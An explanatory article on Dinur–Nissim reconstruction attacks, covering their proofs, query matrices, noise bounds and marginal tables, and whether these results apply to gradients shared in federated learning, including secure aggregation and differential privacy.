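# Dinur–Nissim reconstruction attacks and whether they apply to gradients shared in federated learning

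## What do statistical releases and federated gradients have in common?

A reconstruction attack recovers private records from aggregates such as totals and averages. The attacker treats each released figure as a constraint on the hidden data and searches for data that satisfy all the constraints. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that such an attack must succeed against any database that answers enough statistical queries too accurately. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes the lesson from Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth's textbook: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

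Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on records that stay with their owners. Each participant, such as a phone or a hospital, computes how the model should change to fit its own records better and sends only the result, a long list of numbers called a gradient. Like a statistical release, a gradient is an aggregate over private records, and training requires new gradients every round. Researchers disagree about how much gradients reveal. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that several groups have rebuilt raw data from gradients, while others see no substantial danger in realistic training.

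### Subtracting one total from another

Suppose a hospital publishes every evening how many of its registered patients have lupus. The figure is 417 on 9 December and 418 on 10 December. Each total counts hundreds of people and does not identify any of them on its own. But suppose a reader knows that exactly one person registered on the 10th, and who she is. If nothing else changed that day, the difference of 1 means that she has lupus. If the figure had stayed at 417, the reader would have learned that she does not.

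The numbers come from *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a draft teaching chapter. In its example, the reader is an employer with access to a health insurer's statistics, and the newcomer is a recruit. Nobody has to craft the two questions, because any organisation that keeps a running count up to date routinely produces such pairs.

Data publishers know that comparing statistics for two groups that differ by one person can expose that person's data. *A scalable, aggregated genotypic–phenotypic database for human disease variation* lists this among the attacks its database of genetic and health information was designed to hinder. The database sorts ages into five-year bands, which makes it harder to find two such groups, and refuses any query that matches fewer than five people. The second rule doesn't prevent a comparison between groups of 417 and 418 people, because both are above the minimum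 size.

Rounding helps more, though not reliably. Under the rules for English hospital figures in *Data quality and disclosure control for hospital-based tooth extraction data*, publishers suppress every count from 0 to 7 and round local counts to the nearest 5. With this rounding, the lupus figures of 417 and 418 become 415 and 420. Because the two groups differ by one person, that jump reveals the person's diagnosis just as subtracting the exact figures would. If the true figures had been 415 and 416, both would have been published as 415, and the reader would have learned almost nothing. A newcomer with lupus is therefore exposed at one in every five starting totals.

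Some hospitals add random noise as well. *Balancing Accuracy and Privacy in Federated Queries of Clinical Data Repositories* (Yu and Weber, 2020) describes two American networks, PCORnet and ACT, that hold data on nearly 100 million people. A researcher sends a query to a central hub, which passes it to each hospital, and each hospital returns a count. Both networks mask counts below ten, but Yu and Weber warn that a researcher can still expose individuals by combining several queries, which is why the hospitals audit them. ACT also shifts each count by a random amount of up to 10 in either direction. With noise of that size, subtracting one count from another tells an attacker almost nothing about an individual. Dinur and Nissim worked out how many answers an attacker needs to overcome noise of a given size.

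Some vocabulary makes the comparison with gradients easier. A *record* is one person's entry in a dataset, or one training example. Give each of *n* people a secret value *s*, equal to 1 for those who have lupus and 0 for the rest. A *counting query* asks how many records in a chosen group have the secret attribute, so its released answer has the form

*a* = *f*₁*s*₁ + *f*₂*s*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*s*ₙ + *e*,

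where *f*ⱼ is 1 if person *j* belongs to the group and 0 if not. The last term, *e*, is the *error per answer*: the gap between the released answer and the true one, whether it comes from rounding, noise or anything else. Write the coefficients of each query as a row, stack the rows, and the result is the *query matrix*, with one row per answer and one column per secret. In the lupus example the two rows differ only in the newcomer's column, so subtracting them leaves her secret standing alone. *What is Aggregate?* assumes an attacker who already knows everyone's identifying details, such as age and date of registration, and therefore knows the whole matrix. Only the secrets are missing.

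*Reconstruction* means recovering the values of most records, exactly or nearly, and it does not require a pair of groups that differ by one person. The same chapter gives the example of three men on one city block with a median age of 30 and a mean age of 34. If ages run from 0 to 122, there are 317,750 possible sets of three ages, of which 2,883 have a median of 30. The mean fixes the sum at 102, so the youngest man's age determines the oldest man's, and 31 sets remain.

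### Training on records that stay with their owners

In the hospital networks, as in federated learning, a hub sends out a question, and each site computes on its own records and returns only an aggregate. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed federated learning for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train models on what people type and photograph without collecting that data. They called the phones *clients* and the coordinating machine the *server*.

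A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The *loss* measures how far the model's prediction for a record is from the truth. The *gradient* has one number for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases.

For example, suppose a model with a single parameter *w* predicts a patient's score *y* as *w* times a measurement *x*, and the loss is the squared error (*wx* − *y*)². The gradient is then 2*x*(*wx* − *y*). At *w* = 0.5, a patient with *x* = 3 and *y* = 1 contributes 3, and a patient with *x* = 2 and *y* = 2 contributes −4. A client that holds both records averages the two and sends −0.5. Because this is negative, a higher *w* would fit these patients better, so the server raises *w* a little.

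The average hides both patients from a server that knows nothing about them. But a server that knew both measurements and the first patient's score could recover the second patient's score, much as the reader undid the hospital's totals. Doubling −0.5 and subtracting the first patient's gradient, 3, leaves −4, which only *y* = 2 produces.

The number of records whose gradients go into one average is the *batch size*, *b*; here it is 2. Training repeats the following cycle:

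1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each of these clients computes an update from its own records.
3. The clients send their updates back, and the records stay where they are.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more records, and changes the model accordingly.

One pass through the cycle is a *round*, and *T* is the number of rounds. In step 2, a *FedSGD* client returns the gradient of one batch, which in McMahan and colleagues' version is all the data on the device. A *FedAvg* client takes several training steps and returns only the net change to the model. A phone with 50 records and a batch size of 10, for example, takes five steps to go through its data once, each from a slightly different model, and the server sees only their combined effect. McMahan and colleagues introduced FedAvg to reduce communication, and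 it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than ordinary synchronised training. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) observe in their survey of attacks, *The Federation Strikes Back*, that FedAvg also has a side effect on privacy, because the server never sees the models in between.

The same survey distinguishes two kinds of federation by their clients. When the clients are phones or other small devices, the server picks hundreds or thousands per round, and many drop out. When they are hospitals or data centres, it picks perhaps five to ten, all with large databases and stable connections.

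An individual update can reveal a lot about a user's data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model with at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary, where that parameter's gradient is non-zero only if the user typed the word. Anyone who sees the update can read the user's recent words from the non-zero entries. The server does not need individual updates, however, because step 4 uses only sums over clients.

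*Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the phones' updates. Suppose two phones hold the updates 3 and −4. They privately agree on a random number, say 71. One phone adds it and sends 74, and the other subtracts it and sends −75. The server adds these and gets −1, the correct total. In the real protocol, every pair of phones shares such a mask, and the arithmetic wraps round at a fixed limit so that a masked value looks completely random by itself. Further steps let the server complete the sum even if up to a third of the phones drop out midway. In the keyboard example, the sum reveals that someone in the group typed a given word, but not who.

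### The two settings side by side

| | Published counts | Federated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | One attribute per person, such as a diagnosis | Training records: sometimes only their labels, often everything in them |
| Released aggregates | The number of people in a group who have the attribute | Averages or sums of the records' gradients, or the net change after local training |
| Number of releases | One per query or table cell | One per parameter in every round |
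| Error per answer | Suppression, rounding, random noise | Almost none, unless the operator limits the size of updates or adds noise |
| What the attacker knows | Identifying details, and so who is in each group | The model and usually the training settings, but seldom the records' contents |
| Who attacks | An analyst who sends queries, or any reader of the tables | The server, or anyone else who sees updates |

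The server sees more than any other attacker in federated learning. Outsiders may intercept updates, and a client can study how the shared model changes, but the server receives what each client sends unless secure aggregation prevents it. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) defines an honest-but-curious server, also called a *passive server*, as one that follows the protocol while trying to learn about users from the data it receives. An *active server* also alters the model it sends out, which gives it some of the freedom of an analyst who writes the queries. Either kind of server can attempt *gradient inversion*, which means reconstructing training records from a gradient or update.

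Reconstruction can seriously harm people even when the data look mundane. Steed, Qing and Wu (2024) combined public tables from the US census and the federal housing department, and showed that a simple, inexpensive reconstruction could identify subsidised households that broke occupancy rules in 2010. Such families fear eviction. According to the blog *Ted is writing things*, Os Keyes and Abraham Flaxman found that an attacker could expose transgender people by reconstructing successive releases and looking for records in which the gender had changed. In federated learning, reconstruction could expose whatever a client's model trains on, which on a keyboard includes passwords and private messages. The European Union (2025), in a briefing on federated learning, warns against assuming that the exchanged data are anonymous, but considers reconstruction complicated and expects it to work for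 only a fraction of the training data.

The comparison with Dinur and Nissim is tempting because federated learning involves so many releases. *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) lists the settings for a live English keyboard model: about 6 million parameters, 3,000 rounds, 6,500 phones per round and a batch size of 10 on each phone. Even if the server received only one sum per round, it would have about 18 billion numbers by the end of training.

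Those numbers do not all concern the same people, though. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Japanese keyboard model that Google also trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each. About 8.5 million phones contributed, so the average phone took part in little more than two rounds. A hospital in a federation of ten may well take part in every round. Google has since moved keyboard training to a new system in which phones upload encrypted records to secure server hardware and no longer send gradients, but the problem remains for systems of the older design.

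### When would gradients meet the theorem's conditions?

Dinur and Nissim's attacker tries to recover a fixed set of secrets and knows the coefficient of each secret in each answer. These coefficients form the query matrix. A record's contribution to a gradient depends on the record's whole content and the current model. Gradients have a query matrix only if each contribution is a secret multiplied by something the attacker knows, as it was for the server that knew both patients' measurements.

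The answers must also differ enough from one another. Suppose one answer is *s*₁ + *s*₂ and another is *s*₁ + 1.01*s*₂. Changing the secrets from (1, 0) to (0, 1) leaves the first answer the same and changes the second by only 0.01, so a tiny error makes the two cases indistinguishable. The *smallest singular value* of the query matrix, which is the smallest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, measures this sensitivity to error. When it is near zero, two very different sets of secrets can give nearly the same answers. A model with millions of parameters may therefore supply far fewer useful answers than it has parameters.

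Batch size sets how many private records are averaged into each gradient, and secure aggregation multiplies that number by the number of clients. More rounds give an attacker more answers, but they help reconstruct a given record only if that record, or another from one of its batches, is used again. Noise increases the error in each answer, and operators add it deliberately to obtain *differential privacy*, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a set amount.

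The Dinur–Nissim theorem applies to federated gradients if an attacker can get enough distinct and accurate answers about the same records from them, which depends on the batch size, the number of rounds and the level of noise.

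## What did Dinur and Nissim prove?

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, modeled a database as a string of *n* secret bits, one per person. A *curator* holds the string and answers an analyst's counting queries about any subset of the people, with an error of at most *E* in each answer. Within that limit, the curator may choose any errors, even ones meant to mislead the analyst.

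Real systems seldom accept queries that list people by name, but the attack can do without them. If everyone has a different combination of birth date, sex and postcode, a query can select any subset of people with a condition on those attributes. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, add that an attacker can start without knowing the attributes. A hash function turns each record into a scrambled number, and a query can cover, for example, every record whose number is even. The attacker recovers the secret attached to each number, and can match the numbers to people later, after finding out what those people's records contain.

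### Asking about every subset

Suppose the attacker asks for the count in each of the 2ⁿ subsets of a group of *n* people, then searches all 2ⁿ possible strings of secrets for one whose counts all lie within *E* of the released answers. At least one string passes, because the true secrets do. Any string that passes is wrong about at most 4*E* people.

Nikolov and Bannatyne (2017) give the shortest proof in their lecture notes, *Algorithms and Complexity in Private Data Analysis*. It uses only two of the 2ⁿ answers. Let *A* be the set of people whose true secret is 1, and *B* the set whose true secret is 0. The attacker doesn't know which sets these are, but has asked about every subset, including these two.

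- On *A*, the true count and the candidate's count both lie within *E* of the released answer, so they are at most 2*E* apart. The true count is the size of *A*. The candidate's count falls short of it by exactly the number of people in *A* to whom the candidate wrongly gives a 0. There are therefore at most 2*E* such people.
- On *B*, the true count is zero, and the candidate's count is the number of people in *B* to whom it wrongly gives a 1. Again the two counts are at most 2*E* apart, so there are at most 2*E* such people.

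Everyone belongs to *A* or *B*, so the candidate makes at most 4*E* mistakes. The proof works because every mistake in *A* lowers the count and every mistake in *B* raises it, so mistakes within the same set cannot cancel out.

With 1,000 people and errors of up to 50, the attacker gets at least 800 secrets right, while guessing would get about 500. *What is Aggregate?* also shows from this result that a curator who wants to keep every attacker's accuracy to at most 60% must answer at least one query with an error of *n*/10 or more. For 1,000 people, that is an error of 100, which would make the answer too inaccurate for most uses.

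The attack needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ answers, a number with 302 digits, so *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) describes it as having little practical relevance. According to Dwork and colleagues, however, research statisticians often ask for a "noisy table" from which they could work out any count they later think of. The attack shows that such a table cannot be both private and accurate for every query, because an attacker who held an accurate one could compute all 2ⁿ answers without querying the curator.

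### Asking about random subsets

Dinur and Nissim's efficient attack makes do with about *n*(log *n*)² subsets:

1. The attacker forms each subset by tossing a fair coin for every person, and asks for its count.
2. The attacker looks for *n* numbers between 0 and 1 whose sums over these subsets all lie within *E* of the released answers.
3. The attacker rounds each number to 0 or 1.

Allowing fractions in step 2 makes the search feasible. The conditions on the *n* numbers are then linear inequalities, and finding numbers that satisfy them is a *linear program*, a standard problem that computers solve in time that grows as a power of *n*. Searching through strings of 0s and 1s instead could take 2ⁿ steps.

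Dinur and Nissim proved that if *E* grows more slowly than √*n*, the attack correctly recovers all but a vanishing fraction of the secrets, with a negligible chance of failure. Dwork and colleagues named this outcome *blatant non-privacy*.

Random subsets can expose a wrong candidate because its count may differ from the true count. If the candidate is wrong about *m* people, each of them has an even chance of being in the subset, and each one included shifts the difference between the counts by +1 or −1, depending on the direction of the mistake. If all the mistakes go the same way, the difference averages *m*/2 in size and is easy to notice. If they are evenly split, the difference averages zero but varies between subsets with a standard deviation of √*m*/2, for the same reason that 100 coin tosses seldom give exactly 50 heads.

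A candidate survives only if its count is within 2*E* of the true count on every query, since both must lie within *E* of the released answer. Suppose *E* is 2 and a candidate is wrong about 400 people, 200 in each direction. The difference between the two counts then has a standard deviation of 10 and exceeds the limit of 4 on about two queries in three. A hundred queries would almost certainly eliminate this candidate.

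The attacker has to eliminate every candidate that is wrong about too many people, though, and there could be up to 2ⁿ of them. *What is Aggregate?* calculates the chance of failure for 20*n* random queries and a search through strings of 0s and 1s. If a candidate is wrong about at least 256*E*² people, each query has at least a one-in-ten chance of eliminating it, so the chance that it survives all 20*n* queries is at most (9/10)²⁰ⁿ, which is less than 2⁻²ⁿ. Multiplying by the number of candidates gives a chance below 2⁻ⁿ that any such candidate survives. The linear program also includes fractional candidates, so its analysis has to exclude many more than 2ⁿ candidates, and Dinur and Nissim allowed extra queries for this.

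The attacker fails to rule out a candidate when √*m*/2 is no larger than a small multiple of *E*, so the number of people the attacker may get wrong grows with the square of *E*. That number is a small fraction of *n* only if *E* is well below √*n*.

### What this means for 10,000 people

For *n* = 10,000, the square root is 100, and *n*(log *n*)² is about 850,000 queries with natural logarithms or nearly 1.8 million with logarithms to base 2. The theorem is asymptotic, so the choice of base doesn't matter. It describes how the number of queries and the tolerable error grow with *n*, but it doesn't specify the constant factors. We therefore can't infer from it that an error of 90 is dangerous in a database of 10,000 people, or that an error of 110 is safe.

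Proofs with explicit constants guarantee much less. With 200,000 queries and errors of at most 2, the bound of 256*E*² means the attack gets at most 1,024 secrets wrong. With errors of up to 7, the bound is 12,544, which is more than the number of people in the database, so it guarantees nothing. *What is Aggregate?* notes that a more careful analysis would improve these constants substantially. An attack can also succeed where no proof guarantees it.

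Errors of about √*n* are similar in size to the random variation that comes from sampling. If researchers drew the 10,000 people at random from a large population in which half have the attribute, the number who have it would typically vary by about 50 from one draw to the next. Errors smaller than this therefore do little harm to a study of that population. Dinur and Nissim's theorem shows that such small errors cannot protect privacy, at least when the curator answers many random queries.

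### Fewer queries and wilder errors

The 2003 attack needs every answer to lie within *E* of the truth, and a single answer outside that range can leave the linear program without a solution. In 2007, Dwork and colleagues published an attack that works even if the curator sometimes gives false answers. The attacker asks for weighted sums of the secrets, with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution, and then finds the candidate with the smallest total gap between its answers and the released ones. The number of queries is proportional to *n*, without the logarithms. Up to 23.9% of the answers may be arbitrarily wrong. If the rest are within *E*, the number of wrong secrets is at most proportional to *E*², and if the rest are exact, the attacker recovers every secret.

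The 23.9% threshold comes from the curator's best strategy for misleading the attacker. Suppose the curator wants the attacker to settle on a particular false string. On each query, the false string's answer differs from the true one by some gap, and these gaps also follow a bell curve. The curator's best plan is to give the false string's answer where the gaps are largest and the true answer everywhere else. The false string then fits better than the true one if the corrupted queries account for more than half of the total gap. On a bell curve, the largest 23.9% of the gaps make up half of the total, so a curator who corrupts more than that share of the answers can steer this attack to any false string.

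To do so, the curator must choose the lies based on the weights. If the curator chooses which answers to corrupt without looking at the weights, the attack still works when almost half of the answers are corrupted. If the wild errors are also random and equally likely to be positive or negative, the attack works even when almost all of the answers contain them.

Noise with no upper limit does not help if it is usually small. A curator who adds independent, symmetric noise to each answer must make it at least of order √*n* on almost every answer to prevent blatant non-privacy, and an occasional huge error does not make up for a small one elsewhere. This bears on a common objection, that the 2003 model assumes noise with a strict upper limit. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) stresses this assumption, and the paper on European statistics lists unlimited noise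 as one possible way round the theorem.

A number of queries proportional to *n* can still be large. In the 2007 proof, the number of queries per person grows roughly as 2π/(0.239 − *ρ*)³, where *ρ* is the fraction of wild answers. For *ρ* = 0.139, that is about 6,300 per person, or 63 million for a database of 10,000 people. The paper also covers simpler queries that add some secrets and subtract the others. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) uses the result for these queries in a negative result about counting distinct items.

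A year after the 2007 paper, Dwork and Yekhanin, in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, replaced the random subsets with *n* fixed ones and removed the linear program altogether. Their method is easiest to follow with four people, whose secrets are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and four queries:

| Query | True answer | Released answer |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ | 3 | 4 |
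| *s*₁ − *s*₂ + *s*₃ − *s*₄ | 1 | 1 |
| *s*₁ + *s*₂ − *s*₃ − *s*₄ | −1 | −2 |
| *s*₁ − *s*₂ − *s*₃ + *s*₄ | 1 | 1 |

To estimate one person's secret, the attacker adds the answers in which that secret has a plus sign, subtracts those in which it has a minus sign, and divides by four. This gives (4 − 1 − 2 − 1)/4 = 0 for the second person and (4 + 1 + 2 − 1)/4 = 1.5 for the third. The four estimates are 1, 0, 1.5 and 1.5, which round to 1, 0, 1 and 1 when each is moved to the nearer of 0 and 1. All four rounded estimates are correct, although two of the answers were off by 1.

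The same pattern of signs exists whenever *n* is a power of two, and the attacker can pad a database of any other size with fictitious people. The pattern makes everybody else's secrets cancel in each estimate. The sum of the squared errors in the estimates equals the sum of the squared errors in the answers divided by *n*. In the example, both quantities are 0.5. If no signed answer is off by more than *D*, the squared errors in the estimates therefore add up to at most *D*². An estimate rounds to the wrong value only if its error is at least ½, which contributes at least ¼ to that sum, so the attacker makes at most 4*D*² mistakes.

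Each signed query is the difference between two ordinary counts, so *D* is at most 2*E*, and the attacker gets at most 16*E*² secrets wrong. Dwork, Smith and colleagues state the result in this form, with 2*n* counts, in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*. The attacker therefore recovers at least 90% of the secrets when *E* is below √*n*/13, which is about 7.7 for 10,000 people. Dwork and Yekhanin's original version needs only *n* counts, because the attacker can get the count for the people with minus signs by subtracting the count for those with plus signs from the overall total.

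The attack makes no random choices, so it never fails by bad luck. It is also much faster than the 2003 attack. Its running time grows as *n* log *n*, whereas Dwork and Yekhanin put the 2003 attack's worst case at *n*⁵(log *n*)⁴ with the best linear-programming method then available. For 10,000 people, ignoring constants, that is roughly 10⁵ steps compared with nearly 10²⁴, although linear programs usually run far faster in practice than in the worst case.

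Dwork and colleagues showed that an attacker with unlimited computing time can reconstruct the database as long as slightly more than half of the answers are accurate, even if the rest are wildly wrong. Dwork and Yekhanin explain that exactly half is not enough, because a curator could answer half of the queries from the real database and half from its opposite, in which every 0 is a 1 and every 1 is a 0. The attacker would then have two equally good candidates that disagree about everyone, and would learn nothing about any individual.

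Dwork and Yekhanin also devised an attack on one chosen person that tolerates nearly half of the answers being arbitrarily wrong and takes no longer on a larger database. Suppose a fixed release, such as a set of tables, gives three-quarters of all weighted sums to within 5, where the weights are whole numbers from 0 to 330. By their formula, 330 queries then reveal the person's secret with a probability of at least 75%, and repeating the attack raises that probability. However, an error of 5 is tiny compared with weights of up to 330, and Dwork and Yekhanin call this need for small errors the weakest aspect of the result.

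### How many answers, and how accurate?

People often quote the Dinur–Nissim bound as "√*n*", but that is only one point on a curve. The survey by Dwork and colleagues gives the general form. Suppose a curator answers *m* random subset queries, where *m* lies between 1.1*n* and 2ⁿ. An attacker can then reconstruct at least 90% of the secrets whenever the error per answer is below

*c* √(*n* log(*m*/*n*)),

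where *c* is some fixed positive number. The bound is therefore a joint condition on the number of answers and the error in each.

For 10,000 people, the square-root expression is about 170 with 200,000 answers and about 340 with a billion, so 5,000 times as many answers only double the error the attacker can tolerate. With all 2ⁿ answers it is about 8,300, an implausibly large error to tolerate in counts that cannot exceed 10,000, so *c* must be well below 1. These figures show how the tolerance grows, not the actual thresholds.

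*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* correctly objects that the theorem does not allow an attacker to reconstruct every database uniquely. The attacker may get some secrets wrong and cannot tell which. But an attacker who has nine secrets in ten right can still do harm. The condition also applies to random subsets, and other queries support the same attack only if their matrix has a similar property, such as a smallest singular value that is not too small.

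*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* explains that the efficient attack also works when the secrets are real numbers instead of bits, with a total squared error at most proportional to *E*². *Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries* (2026) lists as an open problem the smallest error an attacker can guarantee for real-valued secrets when all the queries are fixed in advance. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) extends the theorem to databases with more people than distinct kinds of record, and finds that curators then need much more noise.

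A curator who answers far fewer than *n* queries can add less noise. Dinur and Nissim described a curator who adds noise of about √*T* to protect the secrets against any attacker limited to *T* steps of computation. Each question takes at least one step, so such an attacker can ask at most *T* questions. In a database of 100 million people, protection against a million steps would take noise of around 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with a √*n* of 10,000. An error of 1,000 hardly matters in a count of several million. Dwork and Nissim, in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, built on the observation that as databases grow, it becomes realistic to allow fewer queries than there are records.

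Dinur and Nissim proved that no improvement to the efficient attack could make it work with errors much larger than √*n*, even if the attacker can ask more than *n* queries. In their example, the secrets are independent tosses of a fair coin. The curator answers with exactly half the subset's size whenever the true count is within *E* of that number, and otherwise gives the true count. No answer is off by more than *E*, as the rules require. If *E* exceeds √*n* by a logarithmic factor, the true count is almost never far enough from half for the curator to give it, so the attacker learns only the sizes of the subsets, which were already known. With 10,000 people and *E* = 400, the chance that even one of 850,000 queries has a true count more than 400 away from half the subset's size is less than one in ten million.

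That curator is useless to researchers, and the trick depends on the secrets being evenly balanced. With a rare disease, nearly every large subset would have a count far below half its size, and the curator would release those counts exactly. A more useful curator can defeat reconstruction whatever the secrets are by tossing a coin for each of the 10,000 people, dropping everyone who gets tails, and doubling every count among the rest. If 5,000 of the 10,000 have the attribute, the answers to random subset queries are typically off by about 50, and 850,000 such answers would almost certainly all be within 300 of the true counts. The dropped people don't affect any answer, so an attacker can only guess their secrets, and on average gets no more than about 7,500 of the 10,000 right.

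*What is Aggregate?* uses a similar scheme, with a sample of one-fifth, to show that the efficient attack is close to the best possible. The attack succeeds when the errors are well below √*n*, and with 20*n* queries, sampling keeps the errors to about √(*n* log *n*), which is not much larger.

The half-sample is still not private. Its answers are exact counts of the people kept, multiplied by two, so an attacker can reconstruct the sample perfectly. Even an attacker who doesn't know who was kept learns for certain that about 2,500 particular people have the attribute, because only people who were kept and have it add to a count. As *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* puts it, "preventing reconstruction attacks does not mean preserving privacy." A weaker attack, which tests whether a particular person's record is in the database, can also work when errors are above √*n*. The survey by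 Dwork and colleagues gives the example of a database of patients at an abortion clinic, where being in the database is itself sensitive.

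## Which kinds of queries make reconstruction possible?

Dinur and Nissim's attacker asks about random subsets of people, but statistical offices do not publish answers to such queries. Other queries support the same attack if very different sets of secrets always give clearly different answers. For any query matrix, the smallest singular value gives a guaranteed minimum distance between the answers, relative to the distance between the secrets.

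### Solving for the secrets by least squares

Let *A* be the query matrix, with *m* rows for the answers and *n* columns for the people, and let *s* be the list of secrets. The released answers are then

*a* = *As* + *e*,

where *e* lists the errors. Suppose that no error is larger than *β* and that the attacker knows *A*. The attacker looks for the list of numbers *x* that makes the squared differences between *Ax* and *a* add up to as little as possible, then rounds each number to 0 or 1. This is the method of *least squares*, which Dwork and Yekhanin were the first to use against private data. Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012), in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, analyse it for a general matrix. Let *σ* be the smallest singular value of *A*, which must be above zero.

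1. There are *m* errors of at most *β* each, so their squares add up to at most *mβ*².
2. Because *x* is the closest fit, *Ax* − *As* is the part of the error that some change in the secrets could have produced. A part cannot be longer than the whole, so the squares of its entries also add up to at most *mβ*².
3. The matrix stretches every vector by a factor of at least *σ*. The squared errors in the estimates, *x* − *s*, therefore add up to at most *mβ*²/*σ*².
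4. As in Dwork and Yekhanin's attack, each wrong bit adds at least ¼ to that sum, so at most 4*mβ*²/*σ*² bits come out wrong.

In Dwork and Yekhanin's fixed matrix of +1s and −1s, *m* equals *n* and every singular value is √*n*, so the bound reduces to 4*β*².

Step 1 shows a weakness of the method, which is that one very wrong answer can outweigh thousands of small errors. If 20,000 answers are each off by 5, the squared errors add up to 500,000, but a single answer that is off by 10,000 adds 100 million. Minimising the sum of the absolute differences, as in the 2007 attack, copes with such answers. According to Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, this approach needs a stronger property of the matrix, namely that every change in the secrets shows up across many of the answers.

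### The guarantee for 10,000 people

If each entry of the matrix is +1 or −1 at random, each answer is the difference between two counts, so errors of up to 2.5 in each count can produce an error of up to 5 in the answer. Rudelson and Vershynin (2008), in *The smallest singular value of a random rectangular matrix*, give the smallest singular value of a large *m* × *n* matrix of this kind as about √*m* − √*n*. When *m* equals *n*, this formula gives zero, but the true value is of order 1/√*n*.

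| Number of answers | Smallest singular value | Most bits wrong if *β* = 5 | Most bits wrong if *β* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 0.01 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 20,000 | about 41 | about 1,166 | no guarantee |
| 100,000 | about 216 | about 214 | no guarantee |

With errors of up to 5, the bound guarantees nothing at 10,000 answers but guarantees recovery of 88% of the secrets at 20,000. Further answers help less, and the bound never falls below 4*β*², which is 100 bits here. The first row also shows that the number of answers is a poor guide by itself. Dwork and Yekhanin's matrix is also square, but at a similar size its smallest singular value is about 100, roughly 10,000 times that of the random matrix.

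With errors of up to 100, the formula's upper bound on the number of wrong bits is about 466,000 for 20,000 answers and about 86,000 for 100,000 answers. Both bounds exceed the total of 10,000 bits, so the formula doesn't guarantee that any bit is recovered correctly.

The secrets may be unsafe even when the theorem's guarantee is empty. The theorem allows for errors that a curator has chosen to mislead the attacker, and real errors often do less to hinder the attack. Suppose the curator tosses a coin for each of the 100,000 answers and adds or subtracts 100 accordingly. These errors mostly cancel, so each estimate typically misses by 100/√(*m* − *n*), or one-third, and the attacker still gets about 93% of the secrets right.

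### Tables that name nobody

Ordinary published tables name nobody, but people with different known attributes can still have different columns in the query matrix. Suppose a clinic has four patients and publishes four counts of lupus cases:

| Group | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Smokers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Over-50s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
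| Smokers over 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An attacker who knows each patient's age and smoking habits can fill in the 0s and 1s. The last row shows that Ann has lupus. The second row then shows that Ben does not, the third that Cal does, and the first that Dee does not. If Ann and Ben had the same known attributes, their columns would be identical, and the attacker would learn only how many of the two have lupus.

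Government statisticians routinely publish *marginal tables*, which give counts for every combination of a few attributes. With 51 yes-or-no attributes, there are 20,825 ways to choose three, and for each choice a table can give the number of people who have all three attributes and the secret one. That is more than twice as many answers as there are people in a database of 10,000. If the attributes are independent and each applies to half the people in that database, about 1,250 people share any given three, so a rule against publishing small counts would seldom help.

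These counts overlap heavily, however, since the same attribute appears in many of them. If most counts could be computed from a few others, a curator could add noise to only those few and would need much less noise overall. Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and colleagues proved in *The Price of Privately Releasing Contingency Tables* that the overlap makes little difference. When the known attributes are independent coin tosses and there are somewhat more counts than people, the smallest singular value is almost as large as it would be if the matrix had independent rows. Their estimate loses some logarithmic factors, which *Row products of random matrices* (2011) removes. Errors well below √*n* therefore leave nearly all the secrets exposed. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* extends the attack to marginal tables in which a fixed fraction of the counts are arbitrarily wrong.

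Unlike independent coin tosses, real attributes are correlated. Almost everyone who draws a pension is over 60, for example, so a count of pensioners adds little information to a count of over-60s. The theorem shows that marginal tables can be as revealing as random subsets, but not whether a particular release is. To check a particular release, an attacker or a cautious publisher who knows everyone's attributes can write down the matrix and compute its smallest singular value.

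Some releases can be rewritten as counts of a secret attribute even though they don't look like them. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients for whom a diagnostic rule is wrong about lupus, and let *s* be 1 for a patient who has lupus and 0 for one who doesn't. Each patient the rule labels as having lupus adds 1 − *s* to the published number, and every other patient adds *s*. The total is the number of patients labelled as having lupus, minus their values of *s*, plus everyone else's. An attacker who can apply the rule knows how many patients it labels as having lupus, and subtracting that number leaves a query that adds some patients' secrets and subtracts others'.

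The same rewriting works for any sum over records, because a secret that can only be 0 or 1 gives each record two possible contributions. In 2012, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues used this rewriting to attack releases that apply one yes-or-no function to the secret and every possible choice of a few known attributes. The attack works for 186 of the 256 such functions of two known attributes and the secret. They also applied the idea to fitted regression models.

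### A test for any set of queries

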